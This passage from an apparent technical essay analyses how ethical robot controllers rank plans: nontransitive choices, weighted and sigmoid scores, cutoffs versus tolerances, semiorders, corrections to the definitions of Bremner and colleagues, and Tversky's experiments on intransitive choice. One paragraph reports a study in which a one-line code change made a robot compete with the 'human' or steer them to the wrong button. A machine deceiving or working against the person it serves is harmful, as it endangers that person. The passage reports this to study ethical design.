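The probabilities can exceed 5/9. Rubinstein and Segal cite a proof that, with three independent quantities, the smallest of the three winning probabilities can reach (√5 − 1)/2, about 62%, but no higher. In Komisarski's example with four dice, each die beats the next with probability 2/3. In *Nontransitivity in Trybula triplets*, Yakusheva (2026) studies one of Trybuła's cycles in which all three quantities have the same mean and variance, so a cycle does not require one option to be riskier than another, as measured by variance.

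Any fixed score avoids the cycle, though different scores lead to different choices:

| Score | 2-4-9 | 1-6-8 | 3-5-7 | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | none, all tied |
| Longest time | 9 min | 8 min | 7 min | 3-5-7 |
| Chance of arriving within 1 minute | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1-6-8 |
| Chance of arriving within 4 minutes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2-4-9 |
| Chance of arriving within 7 minutes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 3-5-7 |

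For a rescue, the chance of arriving by a deadline is the most relevant of these. The robot has to reach the intercept point before the person does, and it doesn't matter whether another route would have been faster on the day. The robot should take 2-4-9 if the person will be there in just over 4 minutes, and 3-5-7 if the person will be there in just over 7.

A plan's score must not depend on which other plans are on the menu. The robot would violate this condition if it scored each route by its chance of being the fastest available. With all three routes on the menu, the scores are 10/27 for 2-4-9, 10/27 for 1-6-8 and 7/27 for 3-5-7. No cycle can arise within that menu. But if 2-4-9 becomes unavailable, the scores change to 4/9 for 1-6-8 and 5/9 for 3-5-7. The route 1-6-8 tied for the top score on the larger menu but loses to 3-5-7 on the smaller one, which violates Sen's property alpha.

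### Combining everything into a single score

Each of the robot's five measures gives a consistent ranking, but the rankings can conflict, as they do for P and Q. The earlier robots from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory dealt with this by combining their measures into one number.

Winfield and colleagues introduced their e-puck robot with a simplified example in which a person walks towards a hole and the robot has four possible moves. They rated each outcome's danger as 0 if safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The last column, which adds the two ratings, is not part of their example.

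| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Moving ahead and right has the lowest sum. In this plan, the robot bumps into the person before they reach the hole. If danger to the robot counts w times as much as danger to the person, this plan scores 4w + 4 and standing still scores 10, so the robot intervenes only if w is less than 1.5.

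The real e-puck used the same idea with more moves. It considered a grid of 30 points around the hole and the goal, and scored each point by adding functions of its position. One function drew the robot towards its goal. A stronger one drew it towards any "human" in danger, and was zero when no "human" was in danger. Dennis and colleagues note that with suitable weights such a sum can behave like a strict rule that puts humans first, and that the e-puck's designers had chosen such weights.

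To score P and Q with a weighted sum, the designer needs an exchange rate between waiting and walking. Suppose each metre of walking cancels out k seconds of waiting. P then scores 10 − 1.2k and Q scores 15 − 1.4k, so Q ranks higher if k is below 25 and P ranks higher if it is above 25. Either way, the ranking is transitive. But the designer has to defend a particular exchange rate, and Asimov's laws don't provide one.

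### Turning distance into a safety score

A designer can also change the scale of a measure before using it. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, did this in a version of the shell game, again with two NAO robots. The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The ethical robot knew, and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either one. For each of these five plans, it predicted how far from the wrong button the "human" would end up. If d is that distance in metres, the score was

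q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 0 to near 1. The 10 sets how steeply it rises, and it reaches one half at a distance of 0.25.

| Distance from the wrong button | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 0.75 m | 0.99 |
| 1 m | over 0.999 |

The score always rises with distance, so it ranks plans in the same order as distance does. The shape of the curve matters only when the program uses the differences between scores. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot imposed the highest-scoring plan only if the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2. If every plan would leave the "human" at least half a metre from the wrong button, the scores all lie between 0.92 and 1, so the robot does not change its behaviour.

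In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), the same two researchers used this curve for the rescue robot that the 2019 controller replaced. They say they chose the values 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. The rescue robot's condition for acting was stricter than the shell-game robot's, since the best plan had to beat the next best by at least 0.2. The researchers wanted to prevent needless switching between plans whose scores were almost equal. With scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.10, the rescue robot would impose no plan, while the shell-game robot would impose the first even though its lead over the second might be only noise.

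The shell-game experiment also shows that consistent rankings don't guarantee ethical behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of code so that the robot scored its own distance from the wrong button instead of the "human's", and it began competing for the reward. When they reversed the sign of the original score, the robot pointed the "human" towards the wrong button. All three versions rank plans by a single number, so their rankings are transitive.

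### Why the 2019 robot has no overall score

The rescue robot's overall score for a plan combined the person's safety, the robot's safety and obedience. If the person's safety score was 0.75 or lower, the overall score equalled it. Above 0.75, the overall score depended on the robot's safety and on whether it was following an order. Vanderelst and Winfield intended the robot's safety to count only when the person was not at risk.

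The formula does not always have that effect. Suppose that nobody has given an order. One plan would leave the person 0.35 m from danger, which gives a safety score of 0.73. This is below 0.75, so the plan's value is 0.73. Another plan would leave the person at a safe distance of 1 m but the robot only 0.25 m from danger, so its value is no more than 0.50. The robot would rank the first plan higher, although it puts the person in danger and the second does not. This did not happen in the four published experiments, where the robot behaved as Asimov's laws require, but the possibility is easy to overlook because the formula appears to put the person first.

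Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that a single score is fast to compute and easy to tune, but abandoned it because it made decisions hard to follow and verify. Dennis and colleagues had already had trouble verifying the e-puck's decisions. They had to shrink the arena to a five-by-five grid, and the probabilities they calculated differed greatly from the experimental results.

Dennis and Fisher also object more generally that nobody knows how to write human well-being as a function, even though maximising it might be described as the aim of ethical reasoning. A designer can instead identify several ethical features of a situation and decide how to balance them. Techniques exist for optimising several objectives at once, but Dennis and Fisher think they make a system's decisions harder to inspect and verify.

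Bremner and colleagues may still need an overall score to search for good plans. Their planner proposes intercept points by a simple rule that works only for this kind of rescue, and they suggest replacing it with a machine-learning method. That method needs a single number to optimise, and they say an immediate challenge is finding one that reflects the decision module's reasoning.

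## Cutoffs and tolerances on distances

If one plan would leave a person 1.80 m from danger and another 1.81 m, a robot that compares the distances exactly prefers the second plan, although the next sensor reading might reverse the ranking. The robot that Bremner and colleagues built considers orders and its own safety only when two plans are tied on the person's safety, so a difference of one centimetre could make it disobey a human's order.

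Bremner and colleagues' robot treats two plans as tied on a distance measure if both are good enough on it, so that small changes in sensor information don't affect its behaviour too much. Some other ways of making a measure less precise don't keep ties transitive.

### Three ways to blur a distance

Suppose that plans A, B and C would leave the person 1.0 m, 1.4 m and 1.8 m from danger.

A *cutoff* is a fixed level beyond which all values of a measure count as equally good. With a cutoff at 1.5 m, C's distance counts as 1.5 m, and the distances for A and B don't change. C is still preferred to B, and B to A. A plan that left the person 2.5 m from danger would tie with C.

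A *tolerance* is a margin within which two values count as tied, wherever on the scale they lie. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 m. A and B differ by 0.4 m, and so do B and C, so each pair is tied. But A and C differ by 0.8 m, so C is preferred to A. Being tied is therefore not transitive.

The third method is rounding. If the robot rounds distances down to the nearest 0.5 m, A and B both count as 1.0 m and C counts as 1.5 m. The robot therefore ranks A and B as tied and prefers C to both.

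| Method | A and B | B and C | A and C | Ties transitive | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | B preferred | C preferred | C preferred | yes | C |
| Cutoff at 1.5 m | B preferred | C preferred | C preferred | yes | C |
| Tolerance of 0.5 m | tied | tied | C preferred | no | none |
| Rounding down to steps of 0.5 m | tied | C preferred | C preferred | yes | C |

A cutoff and rounding both replace each plan's distance with a new number, and comparing plans by a single number always gives a strict weak order. No such replacement can reproduce the tolerance. A and B would need the same number, and so would B and C, so A and C would also have the same number and C could not be preferred to A.

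The tolerance also violates Sen's property beta. On a menu of A and B, both plans are undominated, but adding C rules out A but not B. The robot's best-plan rule would select nothing from the three, since C is not preferred to B. If a second criterion breaks ties, the three preferences can form a cycle.

### Noise at the edges

Under all three methods, noise can still change how plans compare at some distances. Suppose B's measured distance changes from 1.49 m to 1.51 m while A's and C's stay the same. Under the cutoff, B was worse than C and is now tied with it. Under rounding, B moves from A's group to C's. Under the tolerance, B was tied with A and is now preferred to it, because their distances now differ by more than 0.5 m.

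The rounded value jumps at each step, so rounding can separate two plans whose distances differ by 2 cm and tie two whose distances differ by 49 cm. The position of the steps is also arbitrary. If the robot rounded to the nearest half metre instead of rounding down, A, B and C would count as 1.0 m, 1.5 m and 2.0 m, and none of them would tie.

A cutoff does not blur small differences in distance on the dangerous side, so the robot would strictly rank plans at 1.39 m and 1.41 m, and noise could reverse the ranking. Strict ranking may be ethically right here, since every centimetre could matter when a person is close to danger, but it means the cutoff only partly achieves the purpose Bremner and colleagues give for it.

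A tolerance of 0.5 m never ranks one plan above another when their measured distances differ by less than that. If each measurement is off by at most 0.25 m, a plan that appears more than 0.5 m better really is better. The other two methods can't guarantee that the plan they rank higher is better, but with errors of that size it is at most 0.5 m worse.

A designer who wants a distance measure to affect the choice of plan has to accept either ties that are not transitive or a strict ranking of some values that are almost equal. Suppose instead that values closer than some margin, however small, are always tied, and that ties are transitive. Any two distances are linked by a chain of distances in which each is within the margin of the next, so all distances would be tied and the measure would never favour any plan.

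### Semiorders

*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, presents a theory of preference in which ties (indifference between two options) need not be transitive. Earlier theories generally assumed that they were, but Luce allowed for people who cannot perfectly tell how much better one option is than another.

Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, retells Luce's best-known example. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup, with one cube, and the last, with five.

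According to Suzuki, the economist Armstrong had already argued in 1939 that indifference is not always transitive. The explanation draws on the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner's idea of a just noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect. Fechner's approach was statistical, but Luce wanted a version without probabilities.

Luce called the resulting relation a *semiorder*. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes simplified the axioms, as they explain in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (1958). In their version, a comparison relation is a semiorder if it meets three conditions for any plans w, x, y and z:

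1. x is not preferred to itself.
2. If x is preferred to y, and z to w, then x is preferred to w or z is preferred to y.
3. If x is preferred to y, and y to z, then x is preferred to w or w is preferred to z.

Any fixed tolerance satisfies these conditions. The first holds because no value exceeds itself. The second holds because whichever of x and z has the higher value exceeds both y and w by more than the tolerance, so it is preferred to both. For the third, if w is no higher than y, then x exceeds w by more than the tolerance. Otherwise, w exceeds z by more than the tolerance.

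Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive. If x is preferred to y and y to z, the second condition implies that x is preferred to z or y is preferred to itself, and the first condition rules out the latter. A tolerance on a single measure therefore can't produce a cycle, and every finite menu has an undominated plan.

Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets. The elements of any finite semiorder can be given scores such that x is preferred to y exactly when x's score exceeds y's by more than 1. The threshold of 1 is a choice of unit and could equally be 0.5 m.

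Their proof uses a finer ranking derived from the semiorder. In this ranking, x is at least as high as y if every plan preferred to x is also preferred to y, and x is preferred to every plan that y is preferred to. With the tolerance of 0.5 m, the only preference among the three plans is for C over A. C ranks above B because C is preferred to A and B is not preferred to A. B ranks above A because C is preferred to A but not to B. This single preference is enough to give the order C, B, A, but if the menu held only B and C, the ranking would not distinguish them.

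In Luce's own, more general theory, the just noticeable difference could vary with the level of utility. Similarly, a robot whose sensors are less accurate at long range might need a larger tolerance for longer distances.

Every strict weak order is a semiorder, but some semiorders are not strict weak orders. With three plans, all 19 transitive, antisymmetric patterns are semiorders, and 13 are strict weak orders. With four plans, 183 of the 219 such patterns are semiorders, and 75 are strict weak orders.

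Economists have mostly assumed the stronger condition. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, pointed out that it requires people to tell options apart almost perfectly, and worked out what conditions a person's demand for goods must meet for the underlying preferences to form a semiorder. The robot's program can always distinguish 1.80 from 1.81, but its designer doubts that the difference means anything. Unlike the coffee drinker, the designer can therefore choose a blurring method that keeps ties transitive.

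Transitive ties are useful because they make tied plans interchangeable. *Basic Measurement Theory*, by Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes (1963), proves this for strict weak orders, which they call quasi-series. In their example, people lift pairs of weights and report which is heavier or that the two seem equal, though they add that "seems alike" is often not transitive.

### How the cutoffs affect the robot's choices

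In most of their trials, Bremner and colleagues set the cutoff at 1.5 m for both the person's and the robot's distance to danger. They considered the person or robot to be in danger within 1 m of the dangerous object, so the cutoff left half a metre for simulation errors. For the robot's distance to its objective, they used a cutoff of 0.5 m, the distance at which they counted the objective as reached.

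The cutoffs and tolerances are part of the robot's ethics. Bremner and colleagues note that a high cutoff on the robot's own distance to danger could make it more inclined to protect itself, because two plans would tie on that measure only if both kept the robot far from danger. They argue that labelling the cutoffs clearly lets people see this effect.

The cutoffs also explain why the robot chose the earliest interception point in the first rescue trial but the middle one under the waiting-time rule. In the first trial, both points would have brought the robot within 1.5 m of danger, so it chose the one that was safer for itself. For the later trial, the experimenters halved the danger radius to 0.5 m and lowered both danger cutoffs to 1 m so that the new rule could work in such a small arena. Both points then counted as safe for the robot, so it chose between them by waiting time. If the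 cutoffs had stayed at 1.5 m, the robot would again have chosen the earliest point for its own safety, regardless of the waiting times.

### The published definition

Bremner and colleagues define the cutoff relation in two steps, Definitions 3 and 4 of their paper. In the accepted manuscript, the formula in Definition 3 is backwards. Applied literally with a cutoff at 1.5 m, it would make the robot prefer plan A, which leaves the person 1.0 m from danger, to plan C, which leaves them 1.8 m away. The accompanying text says that the plan written first is the preferable one, and the supplement uses the symbol the same way. The robot's behaviour in the trials also matches the text rather than the formula.

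Let v(x) be the value of plan x on a measure and c the cutoff. The corrected definition for a measure where higher is better, such as distance to danger, is

x is preferred to y if and only if v(x) > c > v(y), or c > v(x) > v(y).

In the first case, x is good enough and y is not. In the second, neither is good enough and x is the better of the two. For a measure where lower is better, such as the robot's distance to its objective, the definition is

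x is preferred to y if and only if v(x) < c < v(y), or c < v(x) < v(y).

Definition 4 then makes two plans tied when neither is preferred to the other.

Consistency conditions cannot detect a reversed formula, because reversing every preference in a transitive and antisymmetric relation leaves it transitive and antisymmetric, with the same ties. A robot that followed the reversed formula would choose just as consistently but pick dangerous plans.

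One of the proofs in the supplement follows the reversed formula. The theorem is that if two plans are tied on a measure, any plan preferred to one is also preferred to the other. Suppes and Zinnes proved this interchangeability for strict weak orders, and Bremner and colleagues need it to prove that the robot's whole comparison relation is transitive. For a measure where lower is better, their proof takes two tied plans below the cutoff and infers that any plan preferred to them must lie above the cutoff, which would make that plan worse. With the direction corrected, the theorem still holds in this case, and the argument is simpler, because no plan is preferred to one that is already good enough.

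A tolerance fails this condition. C is preferred to A, and A is tied with B, but C is not preferred to B.

### A gap at the cutoff

The corrected definition still has a flaw, because all of its inequalities are strict. If a fourth plan, D, leaves the person exactly at the cutoff of 1.5 m from danger, its value is neither above nor below the cutoff, so neither part of the formula can hold when D is compared with another plan. D is therefore tied with A, B and C, even though C is preferred to B and B to A.

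The theorem about tied plans is then false. D is tied with A, and C is preferred to A but not to D. The proof misses this case because it assumes that two tied plans are both on the good side of the cutoff. Assuming that no two plans share a value doesn't rule the case out, since D only has to share a value with the cutoff.

The relation is no longer even a semiorder. Since C is preferred to B and B to A, the third condition requires that C be preferred to D or D to A. Neither preference holds, so no tolerance could produce this pattern. The robot treats D as if the person's distance from danger were unknown.

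A measured distance will rarely be exactly 1.5 m, but a simulated distance is more likely to equal a cutoff exactly. The simulated robot stops 0.5 m from a dangerous object, and 0.5 m is also the cutoff for reaching its objective. In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to walk to the dangerous object. The predicted distance was below the cutoff, so this plan ranked higher on obedience and the robot carried it out. If the simulator had stopped the robot at exactly 0.5 m, this plan would have tied with walking to the safe object under the published definition. The robot would then have chosen based on its own safety and disobeyed the order.

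Changing one symbol closes the gap. For a measure where higher is better, the first > becomes ≥:

x is preferred to y if and only if v(x) ≥ c > v(y), or c > v(x) > v(y).

D now counts as good enough, so it is preferred to A and B and tied with C. For a measure where lower is better, the first < becomes ≤. If the second > in the first part changed instead, giving v(x) > c ≥ v(y), C would be preferred to D, but D would still be tied with A and B.

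The repaired definition is equivalent to

x is preferred to y if and only if min(v(x), c) > min(v(y), c),

where min picks the smaller of two numbers. Each plan again has one number, its distance or the cutoff, whichever is smaller, so the relation is a strict weak order.

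## Ranking criteria in order of priority

With the repaired cutoffs, each of the robot's distance measures sorts the plans into ranked groups. The robot then combines these rankings into a single one by priority, using a lower criterion only if two plans tie on all the higher ones.

### The robot's two comparison relations

Bremner and colleagues define two comparison relations that differ only in their last clause. Plan x is preferred to plan y if one of these holds:

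1. x leaves the person further from danger.
2. The plans tie on clause 1, and x leaves the robot closer to its objective.
3. The plans tie on both of those criteria, and x leaves the robot further from danger.
4. The plans tie on all three, and x has the shorter walking distance (if the robot believes the person is close to danger) or the longer waiting time (if it does not).

The first three clauses follow Asimov's laws and use the cutoffs. Clause 2 represents obedience and applied in the trials only when there was an order. Clause 4 compares exact values.

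The robot's belief about whether the person is close to danger describes the situation rather than any particular plan, so clause 4 uses the same measure for every pair in a round. If the measure could change between pairs, the comparisons could form a cycle, as in the earlier example where each pair was judged by a different hazard.

Suppose a person has ordered the robot to go somewhere, and the robot has three plans:

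| Measure | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's distance to danger | 1.2 m | 2.0 m | 1.7 m |
| Robot's distance to its objective | 0.4 m | 2.0 m | 1.6 m |
| Robot's distance to danger | 2.5 m | 1.8 m | 0.7 m |

Plan x is the only one that carries out the order, but it loses to both others on clause 1 because it leaves the person within the 1.5 m cutoff. Plans y and z tie on clause 1. Neither gets within 0.5 m of the objective, which would count as reaching it, so clause 2 ranks z higher for getting closer. The robot picks z without taking into account that z brings it within 0.7 m of danger.

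If no two plans have exactly the same distance, they can tie on a distance measure only when both meet its threshold. An order therefore affects the choice only between plans that both keep the person at least 1.5 m from danger. When there is an order, the robot's own safety affects the choice only between plans that both carry out the order. If neither does, the robot chooses the plan that ends nearer the objective, even if that plan is only a centimetre nearer and much more dangerous for the robot. Asimov's second law requires robots to obey orders, but it is less clear that it requires this choice, since neither plan carries out the order.

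### Filling the gaps in the proofs

The supplement gives informal proofs of three theorems about the first relation, which ends with walking distance. The same arguments work for waiting time.

**Theorem 1.** *If every criterion is antisymmetric, the combined relation is antisymmetric.*

Suppose x is preferred to y, and consider the highest criterion on which they are not tied. Plan x must rank higher than y on that criterion, so by antisymmetry y does not rank higher than x. The clauses for higher criteria don't apply because the plans tie on those criteria, and the clauses for lower criteria don't apply because they require a tie on this one. Therefore y is not preferred to x.

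**Theorem 2.** *The combined relation is transitive if two conditions hold on every criterion: preference is transitive, and when two plans tie, any plan preferred to one is also preferred to the other.*

Bremner and colleagues work through the case in which x beats y on the person's danger, and say that similar reasoning covers the other cases. The other cases need two more facts that the stated conditions imply but don't mention.

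To see why, suppose x is preferred to y and y to z. Take the highest criterion on which x and y, or y and z, are not tied. There are three possibilities:

- x beats y and y beats z. Then x beats z by transitivity.
- x beats y, and y ties with z. Then x beats z by the second condition.
- x ties with y, and y beats z. Here the second condition does not apply directly, because it lets us replace the losing plan with a tied one, and we need to replace the winning plan.

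In all three cases, we also need x and z to tie on every higher criterion. Otherwise the robot would never reach this one.

The first missing fact is that ties are transitive. Suppose x ties with y and y ties with z, but x beats z. Since z and y tie, the second condition implies that x beats y, which contradicts the tie between x and y. The same argument rules out z beating x, so x and z tie.

The second fact is that if x ties with y and y beats z, then x beats z. If x and z tied, then y would beat x as well as z, contradicting the tie between x and y. If z beat x, then z would also beat y, which antisymmetry rules out. So x must beat z, which completes the proof.

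The second condition thus implies that ties are transitive. The converse holds for any criterion that is transitive and antisymmetric. Suppose its ties are transitive, z beats x, and x ties with y. If z tied with y, then z would tie with x, but z beats x. If y beat z, then y would beat x by transitivity, but x and y tie. So z beats y, as the condition requires.

Together, Theorem 2 and antisymmetry therefore require every criterion to be a strict weak order. The combined relation is then also a strict weak order, because two plans tie overall exactly when they tie on every criterion, and those ties are transitive.

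Each plan has one score on each criterion, so we can write it as a list of scores, starting with the most important criterion. We then compare two plans as we would alphabetize two words, using the first place where they differ. Like alphabetical order, the resulting ranking can't contain a cycle.

**Theorem 3.** *The robot's three distance measures meet the second condition of Theorem 2.*

With the repaired definition of the cutoff, proving this takes one step. Each plan has a single number on each measure, either its distance or the cutoff. Tied plans have the same number, so a third plan that beats one of them beats the other. The published proof has the errors of direction and missing cases described earlier. It also concludes that the third plan is preferred to the first of the tied plans, which it had already assumed, instead of to the second.

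### How transitive criteria can produce a cycle

A ranking can be inconsistent even if each of its criteria is transitive, as plans A, B and C from the discussion of cutoffs show. They leave the person 1.0 m, 1.4 m and 1.8 m from danger. Suppose their walking distances are 1 m, 2 m and 3 m, and that they tie on the two criteria ranked between distance from danger and walking distance.

| Pair | Tolerance of 0.5 m | Cutoff at 1.5 m | Rounding down to steps of 0.5 m |
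|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | tied on danger, so A | B | tied on danger, so A |
| B and C | tied on danger, so B | C | C |
| A and C | C | C | C |
| Best plan | none | C | C |

Under the tolerance, A beats B and B beats C because each involves a shorter walk than the plan it beats, but C beats A because it is much safer for the person. Because of this cycle, the robot would select nothing. Both criteria are transitive and antisymmetric, so a designer who tested them separately would find no fault in either.

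The same problem can arise with any transitive, antisymmetric criterion whose ties are not transitive. Under such a criterion, there must be three plans x, y and z where x beats z but y ties with both. If a lower criterion ranks z over y and y over x, the combined ranking has a cycle in which x beats z, z beats y and y beats x. A designer who wants to be able to add any lower criterion therefore needs ties to be transitive on every criterion above it.

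The gap in the published cutoff definition causes a cycle in the same way. Recall plan D, which leaves the person exactly 1.5 m from danger and so ties with every other plan on that measure, even with the direction of the formula corrected. Give D a walking distance of 1.5 m and compare it with A and B:

- A and D tie on danger, and A has the shorter walk, so A beats D.
- D and B tie on danger, and D has the shorter walk, so D beats B.
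- B leaves the person at 1.4 m and A at 1.0 m, so B beats A.

Under the repaired definition, D beats A and B on the person's danger, which removes the cycle. D would also beat C, because the two tie on danger and D has the shorter walk.

No two plans in this example have the same distance to danger or the same walking distance, so the example meets Bremner and colleagues' assumption about shared values, yet the cycle still arises. The assumption ensures totality, but it matters for totality only in clause 4, because the cutoffs create ties on the other measures however different the distances are.

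Even in clause 4, a designer can't assume that every plan has a distinct value. Two places can be equally far from the robot, and plans that don't involve meeting anyone would tie on waiting time if they all counted as having a wait of zero. A final arbitrary criterion, such as a plan's position in the list, would restore totality without affecting transitivity, though it would have no ethical meaning.

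### Five demonstrations with NAO robots

Bremner and colleagues tested the ordering in five situations in the arena described earlier, where object A was dangerous and object B safe. In the first four trials, the ethical robot ran the same program, with clause 4 switched off. These trials differed only in the two robots' goals and in whether the ethical robot's goal was an order.

| Trial | What the "human" did | Ethical robot's objective | Winning plan | Deciding clauses |
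|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stood still | A, its own goal | walk to B | 3 |
| Obedience | stood still | A, by order | walk to A | 2 |
| Rescue | walked towards A | B, its own goal | earliest interception point | 1, then 3 |
| Rescue despite an order | walked towards A | A, by order | an interception point | 1, then 2 by the definition |
| Rescue with clause 4 | walked towards A | B, its own goal | middle interception point | 1, then 4 |

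The first two trials differ only in whether the robot received an order. In both, the robot treated the stationary "human" as safe, so its two plans tied on clause 1. Without an order, it compared how close each plan would bring it to danger and went to B, although its goal was A. With an order, clause 2 broke the tie before the robot's own distance from danger counted, and the robot walked to the dangerous object.

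In the fourth trial, the "human" walked towards A and ordered the robot to go there too. Moving to any of the interception points would not have counted as obeying, because they were all too far from A, but clause 1 took precedence, so the robot intercepted the "human" first. After the "human" stopped, the robot went to A as ordered.

It is less clear which interception point ranked highest. The earliest and middle points would both have kept the "human" safe, so clause 2 should have determined their order. By the published definition, the middle point should have ranked higher because it is further along the path to A and so closer to the objective. Bremner and colleagues do not name the top-ranked point, but they say the robot initially behaved as it had in the previous trial, where it chose the earliest one.

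The fifth trial used the lower danger cutoffs, so the earliest and middle points tied on clause 3 and the choice depended on waiting time.

Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each situation, so the trials show how the ordering works but not how reliably the robot follows it. No trial tested the walking-distance version of clause 4. The relation is also not total when clause 4 is switched off. If both objects had been safe and nobody had given an order, the two plans would have tied on every remaining clause and neither would have been best.

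### Tversky's experiments on human choices

A robot that combined a tolerance with a lower criterion would follow a rule that psychologists have studied in people. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) calls it a lexicographic semiorder. In Tversky's example, an employer cares far more about job applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. The employer therefore picks the brighter applicant if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. This rule seems sensible for any one pair of applicants, but it can produce a cycle among several.

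Tversky looked for such cycles in choices between five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as a sector of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences and take the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to take the better odds when comparing a with e.

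He first gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short test and kept the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. They could not call the two gambles in a pair equal. At the end of a session, they played one of the gambles they had chosen for real money.

Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and the result was significant for five in his statistical test. The first participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but also e over a in 85%.

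The pattern depended on how far apart the probabilities and prizes were. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed it in a short test with these gambles. Only six did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the probabilities, and eight did when he reduced the gaps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10.

In a second experiment, another 36 students chose between imaginary college applicants, described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. The 15 who seemed to follow the rule returned for a second session. He used their earlier choices to estimate how large a difference in ability each ignored, and gave them five new applicants spaced to match. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle. The best-fitting transitive model predicted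 20%, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30%.

The participants did not notice that their choices were intransitive. One student in the gambling experiment accurately described choosing by the prize when the odds were close and by the odds when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

Tversky also proved a more general result about methods that compare two options by taking the difference between them on each criterion, transforming each difference by an increasing function, and adding the results. With three or more criteria, such a method is always transitive only if every function is linear, meaning that a difference twice as large counts twice as much. The method then effectively scores each option by a weighted sum. With two criteria, the functions may be curved but must be the same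 apart from a change of units. A tolerance is an extreme case of a nonlinear function, since differences below the margin count for nothing.

### Were the preferences really intransitive?

The strongest objections to Tversky's experiments concern what his percentages show. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a lecturer who always holds meetings at the closest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes from day to day, but each day's ranking is transitive. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Under Tversky's standard, this would be a cycle.

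Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether people's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, such a mixture must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For example, if someone ranks x over y 85% of the time and y over z 85% of the time, both rankings must hold at once at least 70% of the time, so they must rank x over z at least that often. Tversky's first participant chose d over e in 85% of trials and e over a in 85%, but d over a in only 55%. This breaks the condition, but the participant's choices as a whole were close enough to satisfying it that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.34).

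Six of Tversky's eight participants broke the condition somewhere, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a statistically significant violation for only one. They also cite a 1985 analysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution and that only one of his results remained significant. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, also objected that Tversky's analysis did not allow participants to have different true preference orders.

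Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the gambling experiment with 18 students, this time without selecting those who seemed likely to be intransitive. They adjusted the prizes for inflation and added two sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the condition, and did so in both sets with cash prizes. With so many tests, chance alone could produce a couple of such results.

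This did not settle the question. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's gambling data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. They compared transitive models with two that allow cycles: a version of Tversky's threshold rule, and a model that weighs differences in odds against differences in prizes. Among participants for whom the models made predictions, one of the models that predict intransitive majority choices fitted two-thirds well and better than the alternatives. The weighing model fitted about a fifth of all participants significantly better than the threshold rule did. In different tests, Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

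There is thus reasonable evidence that some people choose intransitively between gambles like these, but weaker evidence that they do so by ignoring small differences. The statistical difficulty arises only with people, because their rankings may change between trials. A program with a fixed tolerance would produce the cycle among A, B and C every time it compared them.

### Filtering plans one criterion at a time

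The 2015 consequence engine by Dennis and colleagues also uses a priority ordering, but it filters actions instead of comparing them in pairs. The first filter uses the predicted outcomes for humans, and the second uses those for robots. Each filter adds up the severity of these outcomes for each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. The robot then takes the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal.

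In the earlier example of a person walking towards a hole, only the robot's move ahead and right prevents the fall, so only that move passes the first filter. If the person were safe under every move, all the moves would pass, and the second filter would remove any that endangered the robot.

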